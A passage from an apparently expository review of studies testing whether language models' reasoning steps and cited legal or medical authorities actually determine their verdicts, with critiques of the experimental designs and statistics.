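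In an example from Han and colleagues, a model used a patient's MIMIC-IV record to estimate the probability of death at 0.85, mainly because the patient's blood was severely acidic. The researchers then kept the findings the same but added a passage asking whether the acidity came from a reversible metabolic problem instead of continuing shock. The estimate fell to 0.14, and the patient had in fact survived. A different interpretation of the same facts can therefore reverse a prediction. But the example does not show how much the model's own steps contributed to the first estimate, because the passage was added to the prompt and the researchers chose the case as an illustration.

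Mo and colleagues' results hint that written steps may contribute little when a model is given the evidence. They found no meaningful difference between answers with and without a chain of thought. Supplying the trials made OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, put nearly all the probability on one answer before it wrote anything. Editing the steps would show whether they could still change that answer.

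Tests on internal states are also rare in medicine. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) says it is, to its authors' knowledge, the first to apply such methods to language models for healthcare. The researchers used patching to change how three open models represented a patient's gender, which altered predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. But the patches targeted a fact about the patient, not a step in the model's reasoning.

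Some systems summarise a case before making a recommendation. To test whether the recommendation depends on the summary, an experimenter could change one fact in the summary, leave the record unchanged, and see which of the two the recommendation follows. If the model receives only the summary when it makes the recommendation, a doctor checking the summary would see every fact from the record that the model could use. The model could still answer from what it learned in training, so the experimenter would need to change facts that affect which recommendation is correct.

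## Results on court cases, contracts and long documents

A legal conclusion should follow from both the facts and a rule, and lawyers name the rule they rely on. An experimenter can therefore keep the facts the same and change the rule. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this in *Cited but Not Consulted* with seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters.

In their illustrative example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without his consent. One prompt asks whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Another gives the same facts but asks about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Each time, the model reasons step by step, names the legal authority it relies on and gives a verdict. If it finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, its verdict has changed with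 the article. If it finds a violation of both, its verdict has stayed the same even though it named the right article each time.

The researchers adapted this design to four kinds of material. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models.

| Material | Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human-rights cases | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0% to 58.6% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Subject area, from criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% |
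| Confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI) | Clause, from compelled disclosure to non-solicitation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| US precedents (CaseHOLD) | Name of a cited case to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it. The conclusion is fair, but the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. A perfect model would score 100% on naming but would often give the same verdict twice. The prompt also contained the article and told the model to name its authority, so the model only had to repeat part of the question.

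### How often the verdict should have changed

If the prison staff had also beaten the detainee, they would probably have violated both articles, and the verdict should stay the same. The two contract clauses likewise have the same correct answer in 18 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would change its answer only in the other 12, or 40% of the time. All six models tested on contracts changed theirs more often. The paper gives the rates for the full sample and for those 12 agreements, and subtracting one from the other gives the last column here.

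| Model | Changed when the correct answers differ | Changed when they are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |

Overall, the models changed their answers about 64% of the time when they should have and 34% of the time when they should not have. The clause therefore influenced the answers, but much less reliably than it should have. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers at nearly the same rate in both situations.

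The Supreme Court rates also shouldn't be compared with 100%, because the answer should change for only some of the opinions. Each opinion has one main subject area, and 15 of the 30 opinions concerned criminal procedure. The answer should change from yes to no for those 15, and it should also change for any of the others that concerned economic activity. At least half of the answers should therefore change, so Qwen3-14B's 30.0% is clearly too low. Llama 3.3 70B's 76.7% may be about right, since that model classified 96.7% of the opinions correctly.

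For the court cases, the researchers also drew samples in which exactly one of the two correct answers was yes, so every verdict should change. Across five models, 21.4% to 53.3% of verdicts changed on the human-rights cases and 33.3% to 66.7% on the Supreme Court opinions. This is the paper's best evidence that verdicts often don't follow the law in the question.

Ordinary mistakes could explain some of these failures, because a model that gives the same verdict twice has got one of the two questions wrong. If a model judged each question independently and was right with probability *a*, its verdict would change with probability

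$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Gemma 3 12B was right on 83.3% of the original Supreme Court sample. If it were equally accurate on both questions and its errors were independent, its verdict would change in about 72% of the cases where it should. It changed in 66.7%, so ordinary mistakes are nearly enough to explain the shortfall from 100%. Qwen3-8B had the same accuracy, but its verdict changed in only 33.3% of the cases where it should have. Its two answers must have been linked, as they would be if it tended to give the same answer whichever area the prompt named. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from a different sample and cover only the first question.

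### Changing the authority also changes the question

When a model is asked about Article 3 instead of Article 8, its verdict might change because it applied a different legal test or because the new wording made it more cautious. To separate these explanations, Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning. Across five models, the rewording changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, while the change of article changed 31.0% to 58.6%. For each model, the rewording changed between a third and a half as many verdicts as the change of article did, so the verdicts seem to depend on the article as well as the wording.

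In another check, the researchers replaced the second article with a placeholder that has no legal standing. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of the human-rights verdicts, and in both Qwen models it changed more verdicts than Article 3 did. The researchers treat these changes as a sign of general instability and say the problem remains unresolved, but the placeholder is a poor measure of instability. Nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist, so a model that followed the question should switch every finding of a violation to "no violation". Half of the sampled cases were real violations of Article 8, so about 50% of the verdicts should change.

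The samples were also small, with 30 cases per model for each comparison. Qwen3-14B's rate of 31.0% on the human-rights cases has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%. The researchers compared every pair of six models on both sets of court cases, and only one of the 30 differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so the ranking of models is unreliable. The finding that neither size nor legal training closes the gap is also tentative, because it is based on one large model and one legal model, Legal-Δ-14B, which the researchers had to reconstruct from partly published weights. The general result held for a second pair of articles, on fair trials and discrimination, where 46.4% to 65.5% of verdicts changed.

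#### Replacing a precedent's name

The CaseHOLD figures mean something different. The model reads an excerpt from a US court decision that cites an earlier case, and chooses which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. The researchers replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer as before in all 18 usable examples.

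This edit does not change the correct answer, so a changed answer is more likely to be an error than a sign of good reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the excerpt may contain enough information to identify the right statement, which would make the name redundant. The edit is closer to a harmless rewording than to a change of law, so a low rate of changed answers is desirable. A more informative test would replace the precedent with one with the opposite holding and change the excerpt to match.

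### When the verdict forms

The researchers also tried to find out when each model settled on its verdict. At the end of every sentence, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token and compared the possible answers. The phrases "violation" and "no violation" take several tokens, so for the human-rights cases they instead sorted the 200 likeliest next tokens into those that suggest a violation and those that suggest none. The leading answer counts as the label ℓ<sub>i</sub> for sentence *i* only if its score is at least 1.5 times the runner-up's. In a chain of *n* sentences, the model commits at the first sentence after which the label never changes:

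$$t^* = \min\{\, i : \ell_j = \ell_n \ \text{for all } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } n \,\}$$

On the human-rights cases, no model committed to a verdict before it first named the article. The measure could hardly have given any other result, because the models usually named the article in their opening sentence and the first reading comes at the end of that sentence. The result therefore doesn't show that the models named the article before deciding, since a model that had reached its verdict before writing anything would look the same. Sadhu and colleagues recognise this limit.

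They also checked whether the model named the authority again once it had committed. On the Supreme Court opinions, Qwen3-14B did so every time and Legal-Δ-14B never did, yet swapping the subject area changed 70.0% of Legal-Δ-14B's answers and 30.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Repeating the name is evidently a poor sign that the answer depends on the authority, since a model can use an article without naming it again, or name it again in a closing sentence that has no effect on the verdict.

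Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models first restate the authority as boilerplate and then decide mainly on the facts. Their results fit this idea but don't test it, because swapping the authority in the prompt doesn't separate its direct effect on the verdict from its effect through the reasoning steps. An experimenter could test the citation's role by keeping the question about Article 8, rewriting the reasoning step that sets out its legal test, and checking whether the verdict changes to match. Sadhu and colleagues also propose activation patching as a test, but did not run it.

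### Changing the facts and keeping the charge

In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead kept the law the same and changed a fact. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases with the same charge, in which one decisive condition differs so that only one of the defendants is guilty as charged. They also removed evidence from cases in two other collections. When the remaining evidence was insufficient, an untuned Qwen3-8B still found the charge established in 85.0% of cases from one collection and 63.0% from the other. The model rarely rejected a charge that the facts supported.

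Fine-tuning on the pairs corrected 96.3% of the test pairs in which Qwen3-8B had found both defendants guilty, without losing the correct conviction. But on the cases with insufficient evidence, the rate of false guilty verdicts rose to 94.3% and 96.5%. The fine-tuned model may have learned to recognise how the researchers had constructed the pairs. Passing a counterfactual test after training on the same kind of edit therefore does not show that a model uses facts in general. The models gave only a verdict, so the experiment did not test written reasoning.

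*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 changed the statutes it applied when a material fact changed. The model scored 0.74 out of 1 with an ordinary prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought. This score counts any change, including a switch to the wrong statute. The scores for choosing the correct statutes were lower, at 0.69 and 0.71. Asking for a chain of thought made little difference to either score.

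### Support by a source and dependence on it

Checking a model's citations against the document is easier than running any of these experiments, and in law it is what a careful reader would do. In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models cite evidence when answering 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which average 51 pages. For each fact it used, the model had to give the page and draw a rectangle around the relevant region, which human annotators had marked beforehand. An evidence chain counts as complete only if it covers all the required pages and regions and states the facts correctly.

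GPT-5.4 had a complete chain for 29.06% of its correct answers, the highest share of any model tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly but had a complete chain for only 14.04% of its correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Complete chain | Only the regions incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 468 | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 530 | 22.6% | 40.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 570 | 17.4% | 43.2% |
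| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 591 | 14.0% | 44.0% |

Much of the shortfall comes from the requirement to provide rectangles. Without it, between 57% and 63% of each model's correct answers would have complete evidence, and GPT-5.4 would no longer lead. The headline figure therefore considerably understates how useful these citations would be to a lawyer who needs only the right page and an accurate statement of what it contains. Roughly two in five correct answers would still have missing pages or faulty facts.

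A model may have used the document even if the evidence it cites is incomplete. Feng and colleagues had six frontier models, including GPT-5.4, try the questions without the documents, and discarded the ones the models could answer. Apart from lucky guesses, correct answers to the remaining questions must therefore have depended on the document. A complete chain may still be a justification produced after the model had settled on its answer, and DocScope includes no edited facts that would reveal this.

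The legal results in *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) show how an answer can have support without depending on its source. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, each with a legal passage that supports the correct answer. A separate model estimates the probability that the passage implies the written reasoning and subtracts the probability that it contradicts it. Correct answers count as evidence-based (EB) if the result is above 0.5, as lucky guesses (LG) if it is below −0.5, and as weakly supported (WS) in between. The paper then defines

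$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{EB}}{\text{EB} + \text{WS} + \text{LG}}$$

This is the share of correct answers whose reasoning agrees with the passage. Llama 3.3 70B scored 61.5% without special training. The paper describes this baseline as having no retrieved passages, and the matching prompt tells the model to rely on its own legal knowledge, so its answers could not have depended on the passage. Its reasoning presumably agreed with the passage because it had learned the same rules in training.

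Tamo and colleagues then trained four smaller models, rewarding correct answers, the required format and reasoning that the passage supports. The reward for supported reasoning had double weight.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Faithfulness" before | "Faithfulness" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7% | 50.4% | 32.0% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 32.8% | 67.6% |
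| Gemma 3 4B | 47.9% | 48.7% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.7% | 60.7% | 36.6% | 62.0% |

The paper reports a test set of 173 questions, but its percentages and confidence intervals fit 117. With either number, the changes in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance, but support for the reasoning rose sharply. For Llama 3.1 8B, lucky guesses fell from 12.8% of all answers to 4.3%.

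Tamo and colleagues interpret this as a shift from recalling answers to reasoning from evidence. The training may instead have mainly changed how the models explain their answers. If the passage was in the prompt, the trained models could have raised their scores by restating it, even if it did not affect which option they chose. Replacing the passage with one that states a different rule would show whether the trained models' answers depend on it.
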